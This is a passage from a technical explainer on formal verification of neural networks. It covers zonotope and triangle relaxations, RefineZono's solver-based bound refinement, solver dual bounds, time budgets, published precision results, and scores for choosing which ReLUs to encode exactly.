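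x₁₂ = 2.625 + 0.125η₁ + 0.375η₂ − 0.125η₃ − 0.25η₄.

RefineZono then runs an LP for each output. The refined bounds give x₉ ≥ 1, and the triangle relaxation gives x₁₀ ≥ 0, so x₁₁ is at least 2 + 0 + 1.25 = 3.25. For x₁₂, the triangle's sloping lower edge gives x₁₀ ≥ x₈. Since x₈ = x₉ − 2, the difference x₉ − x₁₀ is at most 2, and x₁₂ is at most 3. This proves the property, because the lower bound on x₁₁ is larger than the upper bound on x₁₂.

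Running the MILP and LP steps separately shows what each contributes. The last column gives bounds on the margin x₁₁ − x₁₂, treated as a single expression, which simplifies to x₉ + 2x₁₀ + 0.25.

| Analysis | x₁₁ at least | x₁₂ at most | Margin at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 1.65 | 3.6 | −0.45 |
| Zonotope expressions after MILP refinement | 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.75 |
| LP without MILP refinement | 2.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
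| LP after MILP refinement | 3.25 | 3 | 1.25 |

The bounds in the last row are exact. When the verifier bounds the two outputs separately, as Singh and colleagues do in this example, it needs the LP to lower the bound on x₁₂ to 3 and the MILP to raise the bound on x₁₁ above 2.25.

Bounding the margin directly lets a single LP prove the property without any MILP, since the LP's lower bound of 0.75 is positive. The example therefore shows how refinement works, but proving the property doesn't require refining hidden neurons.

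### When tighter bounds loosen the zonotope

The second row of the table looks wrong at first. The solver improved the bounds on x₇ and x₈, yet the zonotope's lower bound on x₁₁ fell from 1.65 to 1.5, and its bound on the margin also got worse. (The paper prints 1.75 for the refined bound on x₁₁, but its own coefficients give 4.875 − 3.375 = 1.5.)

The slope λ causes this. The lowest value of a relaxed ReLU's expression is λ times the lowest value of ẑ's expression. Raising l from −1.5 to −1 increased λ from 0.4 to 0.5. But refinement changed only the stored interval for x₈, not its expression, which can still reach −1.5. The lowest value of the expression for x₁₀ therefore fell from −0.6 to −0.75, and the bound on x₁₁ worsened by the same 0.15.

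Restricting z to its refined range doesn't remove the problem completely. At z = −1, the lower edge of DeepZ's parallelogram is at −0.4, while that of the refined one is at −0.5. The refined parallelogram has a smaller area, 1 instead of 1.5, but it is steeper, and part of it lies outside the old one. Lowering u instead makes the parallelogram flatter, so the lower edge drops where z is positive.

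A relaxation is monotone if tighter neuron bounds always give a set contained in the old one. DeepZ's rule is not monotone. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) uses the same refined rule and states that its result always lies strictly inside DeepZ's. The proof assumes that a narrower interval reduces both the slope and the error term. The example is a counterexample, since raising l reduced the error term but increased the slope. The refined rule is still sound and can help in practice. In the paper's test on an MNIST network, adding neuron bounds from another method improved the final lower bound from −5.63 to −4.47, on a scale relative to the LP's bound.

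The smallest area doesn't guarantee the best bound on a particular property either. Suppose the verifier skips refinement and uses slope 0 for x₁₀, as in the version that ProveSound checked. The expression becomes 0.5 + 0.5η₄, with range [0, 1]. This parallelogram has an area of 2.5, larger than DeepZ's 1.5, but it gives a lower bound of 0.75 on the margin, which proves the property without a solver. Its upper bound on x₁₂ is worse, however, at 4 instead of 3.6.

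### Keeping the bounds beside the zonotope

Storing the refined interval separately recovers precision that the expression loses. In the example, the stored bound x₉ ≥ 1 and the refined parallelogram's lowest value for x₁₀, −0.5, give x₁₁ ≥ 2.75. A ReLU's output is never negative, so −0.5 can be replaced with 0, and interval arithmetic then gives the exact bound of 3.25. For x₁₂, the intervals x₉ ≤ 3 and x₁₀ ≥ 0 give an upper bound of only 4, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for x₉ and x₁₀ rising together. The zonotope captures part of this dependence and gives 3.5, but only the LP gives 3.

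In general, there is no good way to build the refined bounds into the zonotope itself so that its expressions no longer exceed them. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) explains that cutting a zonotope with a linear constraint may leave a shape that is not a zonotope, and that there is no single best zonotope around it. The paper analyses ordinary computer programs, where the same problem arises whenever a program tests a condition such as y ≥ 0. Its method keeps the zonotope and stores the constraints on its noise terms separately. For one short program whose result always lies in [0, 3], this gave the range [0, 9.72], while zonotopes without constraints gave at least [0, 102].

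*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that adds two linear constraints to the zonotope for each unstable ReLU. To find a neuron's range, the verifier must then solve an optimisation problem over the noise terms instead of adding up coefficients. Because LP solvers slow down as constraints accumulate, PyRAT works with the dual of that problem, which gives valid bounds without an exact solution.

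Step 4 of the loop accepts valid bounds from any source, including methods that need less computation than a solver. *DROWN* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) runs two versions of CROWN side by side. One uses 0 as the lower line for every unstable ReLU, and the other uses z. At each neuron, DROWN keeps the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound, and both versions use these in later layers. This takes about twice as long as the baseline. In the example, DROWN would leave the lower bound on x₈ at −1.5, because that bound depends on the upper line for x₆, which is the same in both versions. Raising the bound to −1 requires considering the ReLU's on and off cases separately, as the MILP does.

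### Why the triangle relaxation can only shrink

The triangle relaxation is monotone. If the interval narrows, the new piece of the ReLU's graph is part of the old piece, so the old triangle contains it. The new triangle is the smallest convex set containing the new piece, so it lies inside the old triangle.

The two lower edges of the triangle, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z (where a is the ReLU's output), don't depend on the bounds. The upper edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and moving either end inwards lowers it throughout the new interval. For x₈, raising l from −1.5 to −1 lowers the upper edge at z = 0 from 0.6 to 0.5. The triangle also enforces the bounds by itself, because its upper and lower edges meet at z = l and z = u. Therefore x₈ can't fall below −1 in an LP that contains the refined triangle, although the zonotope expression still allows it to.

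Refinement can never loosen an LP bound, because every point that satisfies the new constraints also satisfies the old ones, so minima can only rise and maxima can only fall. The resulting bounds shrink the triangles in the next layer, and the same argument applies there. If refinement makes a ReLU stable and the verifier replaces its triangle with the equation a = z, the verifier must keep l ≤ z ≤ u as a separate constraint. Otherwise the LP may allow negative values of z and a that the old triangle excluded.

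DeepPoly and CROWN lose this guarantee because they keep only one of the two lower edges, and which one they keep depends on the bounds. Suppose refinement raises l from −3 to −1 while u stays at 2. Before refinement, u is smaller than −l, so the lower edge is 0. Afterwards, u is larger than −l, so the lower edge becomes z, and the lowest permitted output at z = −1 drops from 0 to −1.

*PREMAP* (2024), on finding the inputs that lead to a given output, argues that tighter neuron bounds also give tighter linear bounds on the ReLU. Tightening can make an unstable ReLU stable, but never the reverse. For a ReLU that remains unstable, the argument always holds for the upper line, but it holds for the lower line only if the verifier keeps the old one, which is still valid on the narrower interval. Singh and colleagues expected DeepPoly to benefit from refined bounds as well, since its ReLU rule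 also depends on l and u. The example with l = −1 shows that not every neuron benefits automatically.

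## Dividing a limited solver budget among layers and neurons

Full refinement takes two solver calls per neuron. In a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the first layer needs no calls and the other eight need 3,200. The calls also get harder with depth, because each problem includes all the earlier layers. A MILP for a neuron in the second layer has at most 200 binary variables, while one for the ninth layer can have 1,600. Even with a limit of one second per call, full refinement could take 53 minutes of solver time per image.

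An early experiment shows how much these calls can help and how quickly the running time grows. In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo (2017) refined the bounds of small MNIST networks layer by layer, spending up to five minutes on each bound. They then used a MILP solver to find the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a chosen wrong digit. For a network with 54 hidden neurons, the solver finished 98% of these searches within 300 seconds, compared with 24% when it computed its own bounds. For 70 neurons, the figures were 67% and 7%. Two larger networks, with 104 and 186 hidden neurons, took an hour or more.

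Fischetti and Jo could reuse their bounds for every image because the bounds covered all possible inputs. Bounds for a small box around one image can't be reused this way, so whether solver calls are worthwhile depends on the time available. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) found that fast methods such as intervals and CROWN led to more proofs under short time limits, and solver bounds led to more under long ones.

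### A schedule for the layers

RefineZono divides the network into three consecutive blocks. It refines the first block with MILPs and the second with LPs, and uses only the zonotope analysis in the third. The user chooses how many layers go in each block.

This order puts the exact solver calls where they take the least time and where a tighter bound can improve the most later layers. Badilla and colleagues suggested a hybrid with the opposite order, using simple propagation for the first layers, LPs for the middle ones and MILPs only for the deepest, because LP bounds are loosest there. But they had allowed up to an hour for each bound, whereas RefineZono allows seconds. Within a few seconds, a MILP for a deep layer may improve very little on the LP. Neither study compared the two orders.

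### Why a solver can stop early

A neuron bound must be valid but doesn't have to be exact, so RefineZono can put a time limit on each MILP and use the bound the solver has proved by then. It must not use the objective value of the best solution found so far, which may not be a valid bound.

A MILP solver tracks an incumbent and a best bound during branch and bound, according to *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, an introduction from Gurobi, whose solver RefineZono uses. The incumbent is the best solution found so far in which every binary variable is 0 or 1. In a network's exact encoding, it corresponds to an actual input to the network. The best bound is the dual bound, which in a maximisation is the highest LP maximum among the subproblems the solver has not split.

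The small network from earlier sections can show the difference. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and its two ReLUs output y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes

z = 2y₁ + 3y₂ − 5,

and the verifier needs an upper bound u on z. The triangle relaxation allows y₁ to be as high as 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and y₂ as high as 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. The first LP therefore has a maximum of 3, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. At that point the relaxed y₂ is correct, but the relaxed y₁ is 1 when it should be 0, so the solver splits on the first ReLU.

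With the first ReLU on, the LP maximum is 2, at the input (1, 1), where the relaxed y₂ is still too high. With the first ReLU off, the LP maximum is 1, at (1, −1), where both outputs are correct. The solver then splits the "on" case by the state of the second ReLU. Suppose that before the first split it had tried only the input (1, 1), where the true value of z is −1.

| Solver stops after | LP maxima of the unsplit subproblems | Dual bound | Incumbent |
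|---|---|---|---|
| First LP | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| First split | 2 (first ReLU on), 1 (off) | 2 | 1 |
| Second split | 1 (both on), −1 (only the first on), 1 (first off) | 1 | 1 |

The dual bound is valid in every row because each input belongs to at least one unsplit subproblem, whose LP maximum is at least the true value of z at that input. If the solver stops after the first split, the verifier can use u = 2, which is looser than the true maximum of 1 but tighter than the bound of 3 from the LP alone.

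The incumbent proves that z can reach a certain value but doesn't rule out higher ones. A verifier that took u = −1 from the first row would treat the neuron's ReLU as off for all inputs, even though z = 1 at (1, −1), and could then certify a false property. In the second row the incumbent equals the true maximum, but the verifier can't rely on the incumbent because the solver has not yet ruled out values up to 2. For a lower bound, the dual bound is instead the smallest LP minimum among the unsplit subproblems, and the incumbent may be too high.

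A solver may stop slightly early even when it reports an optimal solution. By default, Gurobi stops once the incumbent's objective value and the dual bound differ by less than 0.01% of the incumbent's absolute value, according to its *MIPGap* documentation. A verifier should therefore use the dual bound in this case too.

When the solver ran out of time before finding a dual bound, Badilla and colleagues used a bound propagated from the previous layer. RefineZono can likewise keep its zonotope bound, because it replaces a bound only with a tighter one. Once the solver has finished the first LP of a MILP, its dual bound is at least as tight as the bound from an LP call with the same neuron bounds. A MILP therefore takes longer than an LP, but it can give a looser bound only if the time limit is too short to finish that first LP.

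### Ranking the neurons in a layer

Within a layer, RefineZono first discards the neurons that the fast analysis has proved to be off, because their ReLUs output zero whatever the exact bounds are. The remaining neurons, including those already proved to be on, are candidates for refinement. MIPVerify stops tightening a neuron's bounds once its ReLU is stable, but those bounds can still affect an LP in a later layer. In the worked example of the previous section, x₇ was always positive, and raising its lower bound from 0.5 to 1 helped give the exact bound on output A.

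RefineZono then ranks the candidates in two ways. One ranking goes by the width of the interval, u − l, with the widest first. The other goes by the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's outgoing weights, with the largest first. These are the weights of the affine layer that follows the ReLU. RefineZono adds each neuron's two positions and gives priority to the neurons with the lowest totals. For example:

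| Neuron | Width | Sum of absolute outgoing weights | Positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 1st and 3rd | 4 |
| Q | 5 | 3 | 2nd and 1st | 3 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 3rd and 2nd | 5 |

Neuron Q comes first. Adding the widths and weights themselves would have put P first, but only because the widths are larger numbers. Using both criteria makes sense because a wide interval leaves more room for error, and large outgoing weights pass more of that error on to the next layer.

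The ranking needs no solver calls, but it leaves out several things that affect how useful refinement is. For example, a neuron with bounds of 1 and 9 has a stable ReLU that adds no error of its own, while a neuron with a narrower interval, from −2 to 2, does add error. The ranking also doesn't account for how far the solver will move a bound, or whether the neuron affects the margin the verifier is trying to prove. The next section covers the separate problem of choosing which ReLUs get binary variables inside a single MILP.

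### Time limits and settings

RefineZono uses the ranking to set time limits. The top-ranked neurons form a first group, and each of their solver calls may take up to T seconds. RefineZono then multiplies the average time of these calls by a factor β to get the limit for each call in a second group. For example, if the first group's calls average 0.6 seconds and β = 0.5, each call in the second group may take up to 0.3 seconds.

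For fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues refined layers 2 to 4 with MILPs and the rest with LPs, using T = 1 second and β = 0.5. The first group contained a smaller share of the candidates in deeper layers, both among the MILP layers and among the LP layers. The second group contained all the remaining candidates, so the solver worked on every candidate and the ranking only determined which ones got more time.

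For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, RefineZono raised T to 6 seconds because colour images have more input values, which makes each problem slower to solve. In convolutional networks, the convolutional layers had too many candidates to refine, so RefineZono refined only the fully connected layers, which usually come at the end. It used MILPs with a limit of 10 seconds, or LPs with a limit of 15 seconds for the largest network. The solver calls in these networks were therefore in the deeper layers, the opposite of the schedule for fully connected networks.

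Singh and colleagues tried several settings for each network and kept those with the best balance of precision and time. This tuning doesn't affect soundness, but a user with a new network may need to repeat it to get similar results. *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, documentation from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab for the toolkit that includes RefineZono, also warns that results depend on processor speed, because a faster machine gets further within the same time limit. It recommends limits of 10 seconds for fully connected networks in the toolkit's newer refinement mode, which starts from DeepPoly.

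### Precision and time in 2019

Singh and colleagues tested incomplete certification on ten networks, using the correctly classified images among the first 100 in each test set. They chose ε values too large for RefineZono's complete mode to be practical. In the table, "robust" marks networks trained with DiffAI, which uses a fast verifier's analysis during training. The times are averages per image.

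| Network | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | robust | 0.07 | 38%, 0.6 s | 53%, 0.3 s | 53%, 381 s |
| MNIST 6×100 | ordinary | 0.02 | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | ordinary | 0.02 | 28%, 1.0 s | 44%, 0.3 s | 59%, 246 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 13%, 1.8 s | 32%, 0.5 s | 39%, 567 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
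| MNIST ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 s | 13%, 6.0 s | 21%, 748 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | robust | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | robust | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s | 97%, 665 s |
| CIFAR-10 6×100 | ordinary | 0.0012 | 31%, 4.0 s | 46%, 0.6 s | 46%, 765 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | robust | 0.03 | 17%, 5.8 s | 21%, 20 s | 21%, 550 s |

RefineZono certified more images than DeepPoly on six networks and the same share on the other four. Comparing it with DeepZ shows more clearly what the solver added, because RefineZono starts from DeepZ's analysis. Refinement raised precision by 36 percentage points on the 6×100 MNIST network and by 26 on the 9×200 one. On the CIFAR-10 6×100 network, it added 15 points and took nearly 13 minutes per image. DeepPoly, which simply uses a different relaxation, gained the same 15 points over DeepZ in 0.6 seconds.

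On a ten-core processor, RefineZono needed about 16 minutes of computing for each image it certified beyond DeepPoly's total on the 6×100 MNIST network, and almost three hours on the 9×200 network. The tie on ConvSuper is weak evidence about refinement because DeepZ had already certified 97% of the images. The researchers couldn't make the test harder with a larger ε because DeepZ became too slow.

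With at most 100 images per network, one percentage point is only about one image. Later in 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, compared the verifiers on the first 1,000 images. For three of the ordinarily trained MNIST networks, they used the same ε as before:

| Network | Correctly classified | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
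|---|---|---|---|
| 6×200 | 972 | 292 | 341 |
| 9×200 | 950 | 259 | 316 |
| ConvSmall | 980 | 158 | 179 |

RefineZono was still ahead on all three, but by less. Its lead on ConvSmall fell from eight percentage points to about two. The larger test also included four networks trained for robustness by various methods. RefineZono tied with DeepPoly on one of these and lost on the other three, so refining a few layers did not always make up for starting from a weaker analysis. On ConvBig, at ε = 0.3, RefineZono certified 648 images and DeepPoly certified 711.

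Many images also remained undecided. For the 9×200 network at ε = 0.015, RefineZono certified 316 of the 950 correctly classified images as robust, while the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich gives an upper limit of 911. These results reflect the methods of 2019. Current verifiers work differently, and some, such as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), tighten hidden-layer bounds with much less computation while they split the problem into cases.

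### Testing the ranking

To check whether the ranking picks out important neurons, Singh and colleagues reversed it on the 9×200 MNIST network, so the neurons with the highest totals went into the first group and got the longer time limit. The average runtime barely changed, but RefineZono failed to certify two images it had certified with the normal order.

This is weak evidence for the ranking. If the order made no difference, those two images would still both favour the normal order a quarter of the time by chance. The test also covered only one network, and the researchers reported no comparison with a random order or with ranking by width alone.

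The solver still worked on every candidate neuron after the reversal, so the test changed only the time spent on each one. The small loss therefore doesn't show that the choice of neurons is unimportant. A stronger test would refine only the top-ranked neurons, leave the rest with their zonotope bounds, and compare the result with that of refining the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

### Why robust training made refinement cheaper

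The number of neurons was a poor predictor of RefineZono's runtime. On MNIST, the ConvBig network has 34,688 neurons and took 193 seconds per image, while ConvSmall has 3,604 neurons and took 748 seconds. Both tests used the same solver settings and machine, but the ConvBig test used a larger ε.

Singh and colleagues explain that networks trained for robustness leave fewer candidates, and that those candidates are easier for the solver to refine. Such training can make many ReLUs stable around each image. Proving a ReLU off with the fast analysis removes two solver calls, and every stable ReLU makes the later MILPs smaller.

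The number of candidates can depend heavily on how a network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with identical architecture, one trained to minimise a proved bound on the worst-case error and the other trained on attacked images. At ε = 0.1, MIPVerify proved an average of 3,130 of the 4,804 ReLUs to be off in the first network and 875 in the second. Under RefineZono's rule, that would leave about 1,670 candidates in the first network and 3,930 in the second.

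Robust training did not always make refinement faster. The robustly trained 5×100 network took 381 seconds per image, almost twice as long as the normally trained 6×100 network, despite having 100 fewer neurons. The researchers tested the 5×100 network at ε = 0.07 and the 6×100 network at 0.02. A larger input box widens the neuron bounds and can make more ReLUs unstable, which may have outweighed the benefit of robust training.

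## Encoding only some ReLUs exactly

RefineZono solves MILPs for the early layers and LPs for the later ones, so each solver call uses binary variables for either all the unstable ReLUs before a neuron or none of them. A partial MILP uses binary variables for a chosen set of ReLUs, which Liao and colleagues call "open", and keeps the triangle relaxation for the others. It is an LP when no ReLUs are open and the exact encoding when all the unstable ones are.

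The bounds are valid whichever ReLUs are opened, and opening one more never loosens them. A bad choice therefore only wastes time and leaves the bounds looser than they could be.

### Targets and open ReLUs

The target is the neuron whose bounds the solver is computing. RefineZono, from Singh and colleagues, ranks targets to set how long the solver may work on each one. With a partial MILP, the verifier must also choose which earlier ReLUs to encode exactly for each target. The best choice can differ between targets, and even between the lower and upper bounds of the same target.

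Choosing which neurons to target and choosing which ReLUs to encode exactly require separate rankings, as the worked example with x₇ = x₅ − x₆ + 1 shows. The bounds on x₄ are exact from the start, so a solver call to tighten them would gain nothing. But the ReLU that turns x₄ into x₆ is the only source of error in the bounds on x₇, so it is the one to encode exactly when x₇ is the target.

*Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) uses a single ranked list to decide which neurons' activation functions get a binary variable and which neurons' ranges to recompute. For each neuron near the top of the list, the algorithm adds the variable to the activation function's encoding, then recomputes the range. It ranks neurons by the width of their range, divided by the number of pieces already used to encode the activation function and, in fully connected layers, multiplied by the outgoing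 weight.

On one of Huang and colleagues' convolutional MNIST networks, the first pass through the layers narrowed the output range by 28% to 32% on four images. Three more passes took about 39 minutes per image and did not narrow the range further. They suspected that Gurobi's preprocessing had removed most of the new binary variables, and they concluded that their ranking was not picking the most important neurons.

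### The layer-by-layer algorithm

Liao and colleagues kept the idea of many small MILPs but chose the open ReLUs separately for each target. Given a number K, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the known bounds on the inputs.
2. Go through the layers in order, and take each neuron in the layer as a target.
3. Choose the K earlier ReLUs that matter most for that target.
4. Minimise and maximise the target's pre-activation with those K ReLUs open. Use the stored bounds of all earlier neurons as constants in the encoding and as constraints.
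5. Store the results and use them for later layers.

A network with N neurons needs at most 2N solver calls. In each call, the K open ReLUs have at most 2ᴷ on/off patterns, and each pattern leaves an LP. The worst-case time is therefore proportional to

N · 2ᴷ · LP(N),

where LP(N) is the time to solve an LP with N variables. The number of calls grows linearly with the number of neurons, and only K appears in the exponent. Exact verification needs just a few calls, one for each output, but each can involve up to 2ᴺ patterns.

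Actual running times are usually far below these worst cases. On one MNIST image, calls for a network labelled 5×100 took 0.41 seconds on average and 1.87 seconds at most. Running time also depends heavily on the size of the input box. On the same image, calls for a 6×500 network averaged 1.4 seconds at ε = 0.035 but 44.6 seconds at ε = 0.1. The latter is close to the ε of about 0.11 at which the image has a counterexample.

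Hybrid MILP, the verifier that uses this algorithm, opens fewer ReLUs for targets in deeper layers. For the fully connected networks, it opens at least 48 for a target in the second layer, 21 in the third, 11 in the fourth and 6 in the fifth. By the eighth layer, it may open only one. Liao and colleagues chose these numbers so that each hidden layer takes about the same time. This schedule is a gradual version of RefineZono's. For output targets, Hybrid MILP opens at least 14 ReLUs, because there are few of these targets and they decide the result.

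Convolutional networks need different settings. For CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 ReLUs, Hybrid MILP opens 200 ReLUs for targets in the second layer and none for targets in the third. For an output target, it starts with 45 and adds more, up to 300, until the solver's incumbent for the minimum margin is about 0.1. The minimum can't be higher than the incumbent, so if the incumbent is below zero, that set of open ReLUs can't prove the property however long the solver runs. The proof still has to come from the dual bound.

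### Scores that use only bounds and weights

Ideally, the verifier would choose the K ReLUs using each one's gain, which is how much the target's bound would improve if only that ReLU were encoded exactly. Computing the true gains requires solving one small MILP per candidate. Scores estimate them with less computation.

When Liao and colleagues compared their method with that of Huang's group, they used the score

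|w| (u − l),

where l and u are the bounds on the ReLU's input and w is its weight into the target. This score covers only ReLUs in the layer just before the target. It also gives the same number for the target's lower and upper bounds, although a loose ReLU often affects only one of them. For the target x₇, the ReLU that produces x₆ has weight −1 and width 2, so it scores 2 for both bounds. Opening it improves the lower bound, but the upper bound is already exact.

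The global scores come from branch and bound, where the solver has to choose which ReLU to split next. Trying every split and computing the bounds of the resulting subproblems is the most thorough method, but it is too slow for networks with thousands of ReLUs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates the effect of every split in a single backward pass through the network. Its verifier, BaBSR, then splits the ReLU with the highest estimate.

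The backward pass computes a number λ for each ReLU, which estimates how much the target's bound moves when the ReLU's output increases by one. For an upper bound on target t, a ReLU b in the layer just before it has λ_b = w_bt, the weight from b to t. For a ReLU a in an earlier layer,

λ_a = Σ_b w_ab r_b λ_b,

where the sum runs over the neurons b in the layer after a. The factor r_b is u_b/(u_b − l_b) if b's ReLU is unstable, 1 if it is always on and 0 if it is always off. For a lower bound, the pass starts from −w_bt instead. If neuron a adds no constant to its weighted sum, its global score is

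max(0, λ_a) · (−u_a l_a)/(u_a − l_a).

The fraction is the height of the triangle at z = 0, which is the largest error the relaxation can make at that ReLU. The score multiplies this error by its estimated effect on the target, and it is zero if a higher output from the ReLU would not loosen the bound. If the neuron adds a constant, the score has another term.

In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) changed this extra term to favour splits that improve both subproblems instead of only one. Their branching rule uses the score to shortlist up to two ReLUs per layer, then computes bounds for each shortlisted split. Liao and colleagues adopted only the score.

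A ReLU's global score can differ between the target's two bounds. For x₆, the score is 0.5 for the lower bound on x₇ and 0 for the upper bound, and both are exactly right. Global scores are less reliable when another unstable ReLU, b, lies between the candidate and the target, because r_b is a compromise between b being on and off. Suppose the candidate has bounds −1 and 1 and feeds b with weight −1, b feeds the target with weight −1, and r_b is 0.5. The global score is then 0.25. If b is clearly on at the LP's solution, the whole correction passes through it and the gain can be 0.5, but if b is clearly off, nothing passes through and the gain is 0.

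### Solution-aware scoring

Solution-aware scoring, which Liao and colleagues introduced, removes some of this guesswork by first solving one LP with no open ReLUs. The LP's solution gives each earlier neuron n a pre-activation z_n and an output y_n. If y_n equals max(0, z_n), the relaxation makes no error at that ReLU. Otherwise, the difference between the two is the amount of the triangle's slack that the solution uses there.

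For an upper bound on the target t, a ReLU b in the layer just before it has the score

S(b) = w_bt (y_b − max(0, z_b)).

If w_bt is negative, the LP makes y_b as small as the triangle allows, which is max(0, z_b), and the score is 0. For a lower bound, the sign of w_bt is reversed.

In the worked example, the LP minimum of x₇ is 0.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the LP sets x₆ to 0.5 instead of its true value, 0. Since x₆ has weight −1 in x₇, its score for the lower bound is 0.5. Giving its ReLU a binary variable raises the bound from 0.5 to 1, a gain equal to the score. The LP maximum of x₇ is 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the LP sets x₆ to its true value, 0. Its score for the upper bound is therefore 0, and the verifier doesn't need a binary variable because 3 is already the exact bound.

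For a ReLU a two layers before the target, correcting its output also changes the neurons in between. Let δ = max(0, z_a) − y_a be the correction, which is zero or negative. Each neuron b in the next layer then has its pre-activation shifted by δ_b = w_ab δ. The change in b's output, d_b, depends on b's weight into the target and on whether b is on:

- If w_bt > 0, then d_b = r_b δ_b.
- If w_bt < 0 and z_b ≥ 0, then d_b = max(δ_b, −z_b).
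- If w_bt < 0 and z_b < 0, then d_b = max(0, z_b + δ_b).

The score adds up the effects on the target:

S(a) = −Σ_b w_bt d_b.

When w_bt is positive, the LP puts y_b on the upper edge of b's triangle, so the output moves along that edge with slope r_b. When w_bt is negative, the LP sets y_b to its true value max(0, z_b), and d_b is the change in that value. This output cannot fall below zero, and if b is off, it stays at zero unless the shift turns b on.

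The margin in the worked example, x₉ + 2x₁₀ + 0.25, illustrates the formula. Its LP minimum is 0.75, again at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where x₆ is 0.5 too high. Correcting x₆ raises both x₇ and x₈ by 0.5. The ReLU after x₇ is always on, so x₉ rises by 0.5. But x₈ only rises from −1.5 to −1, so x₁₀ stays at 0. The score is therefore 0.5, and opening the ReLU does raise the bound by 0.5, to 1.25. The global score would be 0.9, because it is calculated as if 40% of the change in x₈ passed through to x₁₀.

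The scores can also disagree about which ReLU to open first. The earlier example with z = 2y₁ + 3y₂ − 5 has two ReLUs whose inputs both range over [−2, 2], and the LP gives an upper bound of 3 on z:

| Score for the upper bound on z | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times width | 8 | 12 |
| Global | 2 | 3 |
| Solution-aware | 2 | 0 |
| Actual gain from opening this ReLU alone | 1 | 0 |

Weight times width and the global score both give the higher score to y₂, which has the larger weight. But y₂ already has its true value at the LP solution, so encoding only y₂ exactly leaves the bound at 3. Solution-aware scoring correctly picks y₁. It predicts a gain of 2, but the actual gain is 1 because the LP solution can move to a different input once y₁ is exact.

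### An upper bound on the gain

Liao and colleagues state that a ReLU's solution-aware score is never smaller than the gain from opening that ReLU alone. If so, a score of 0 means that opening that ReLU alone gains nothing. A global score can be smaller than the gain, as in the example where the gain is 0.5 and the score is 0.25.

For an upper bound on the target, the proof starts from the LP's solution and builds a point that the program with ReLU a open should also allow:

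1. Keep the inputs, all values before a, and the outputs of the other ReLUs in a's layer. Replace y_a with max(0, z_a), which satisfies the exact encoding of a.
2. Shift the pre-activation of each neuron b in the next layer by δ_b, so the affine equations still hold.
3. Change b's output by d_b. If w_bt > 0, the output stays on the upper edge of b's triangle. If w_bt < 0, it is the true ReLU output for the shifted pre-activation.
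4. The target's value at the new point is the LP maximum minus S(a). If the program with a open allows this point, its maximum is at least that high, so the gain is at most S(a).

For a ReLU just before the target, steps 2 and 3 aren't needed and the proof is complete. The published proof has a gap for a ReLU two layers back, because step 3 works only if the shifted pre-activation of b still lies between the stored bounds l_b and u_b, and the proof doesn't show that it does. This condition is needed because the triangle has no points outside that interval and the algorithm also adds the stored bounds as constraints.

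The condition would always hold if the stored bounds came from an LP over the same triangles with no open ReLUs. Those bounds would cover every point that satisfies the relaxed constraints of the earlier layers, including the shifted point. But the algorithm stores bounds from partial MILPs, which can be tighter and may exclude the shifted point.

A small extension of the worked example shows that the guarantee can then fail. It adds a neuron x₆′ that computes the same value as x₆ with its own ReLU, and a neuron x₇′ = x₆ − x₆′ + 1 in the next layer. The true value of x₇′ is always 1. Suppose the verifier has found this with exact solving and stored l = u = 1, but has only the LP's bounds of 0.5 and 3 for x₇, perhaps because the solver ran out of time on it. Both x₇ and x₇′ are always on, and the target is their sum.

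The stored bounds on x₇′ force x₆′ to equal x₆ in the LP. The LP minimum of the target is 1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where both x₆ and x₆′ are 0.5 instead of 0. Correcting only x₆ raises x₇ by 0.5 and lowers x₇′ by 0.5, so the score is 0. But lowering x₇′ to 0.5 would violate its stored bounds. If the solver encodes the ReLU for x₆ exactly, x₇ can't fall below 1 and x₇′ remains 1, so the target's lower bound rises from 1.5 to 2 even though the score is 0.

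The bounds remain valid, since the score only decides which ReLUs to encode exactly. A verifier could detect the problem by comparing each shifted pre-activation with its stored bounds before relying on a low score. The example needs bounds of uneven quality on a network built for the purpose, and it doesn't show how often the guarantee fails in practice.

The proposition also covers only one ReLU at a time. In the example with y₁ and y₂, opening y₂ alone gains nothing, but once y₁ is open, opening y₂ lowers the bound from 2 to 1. So a ReLU with a score of 0 can still help as part of a larger set. The joint gain from opening several ReLUs in the layer just before the target is at most the sum of their scores, because the proof's correction can be applied to all their outputs at once. This limit still doesn't identify the best set of K ReLUs.

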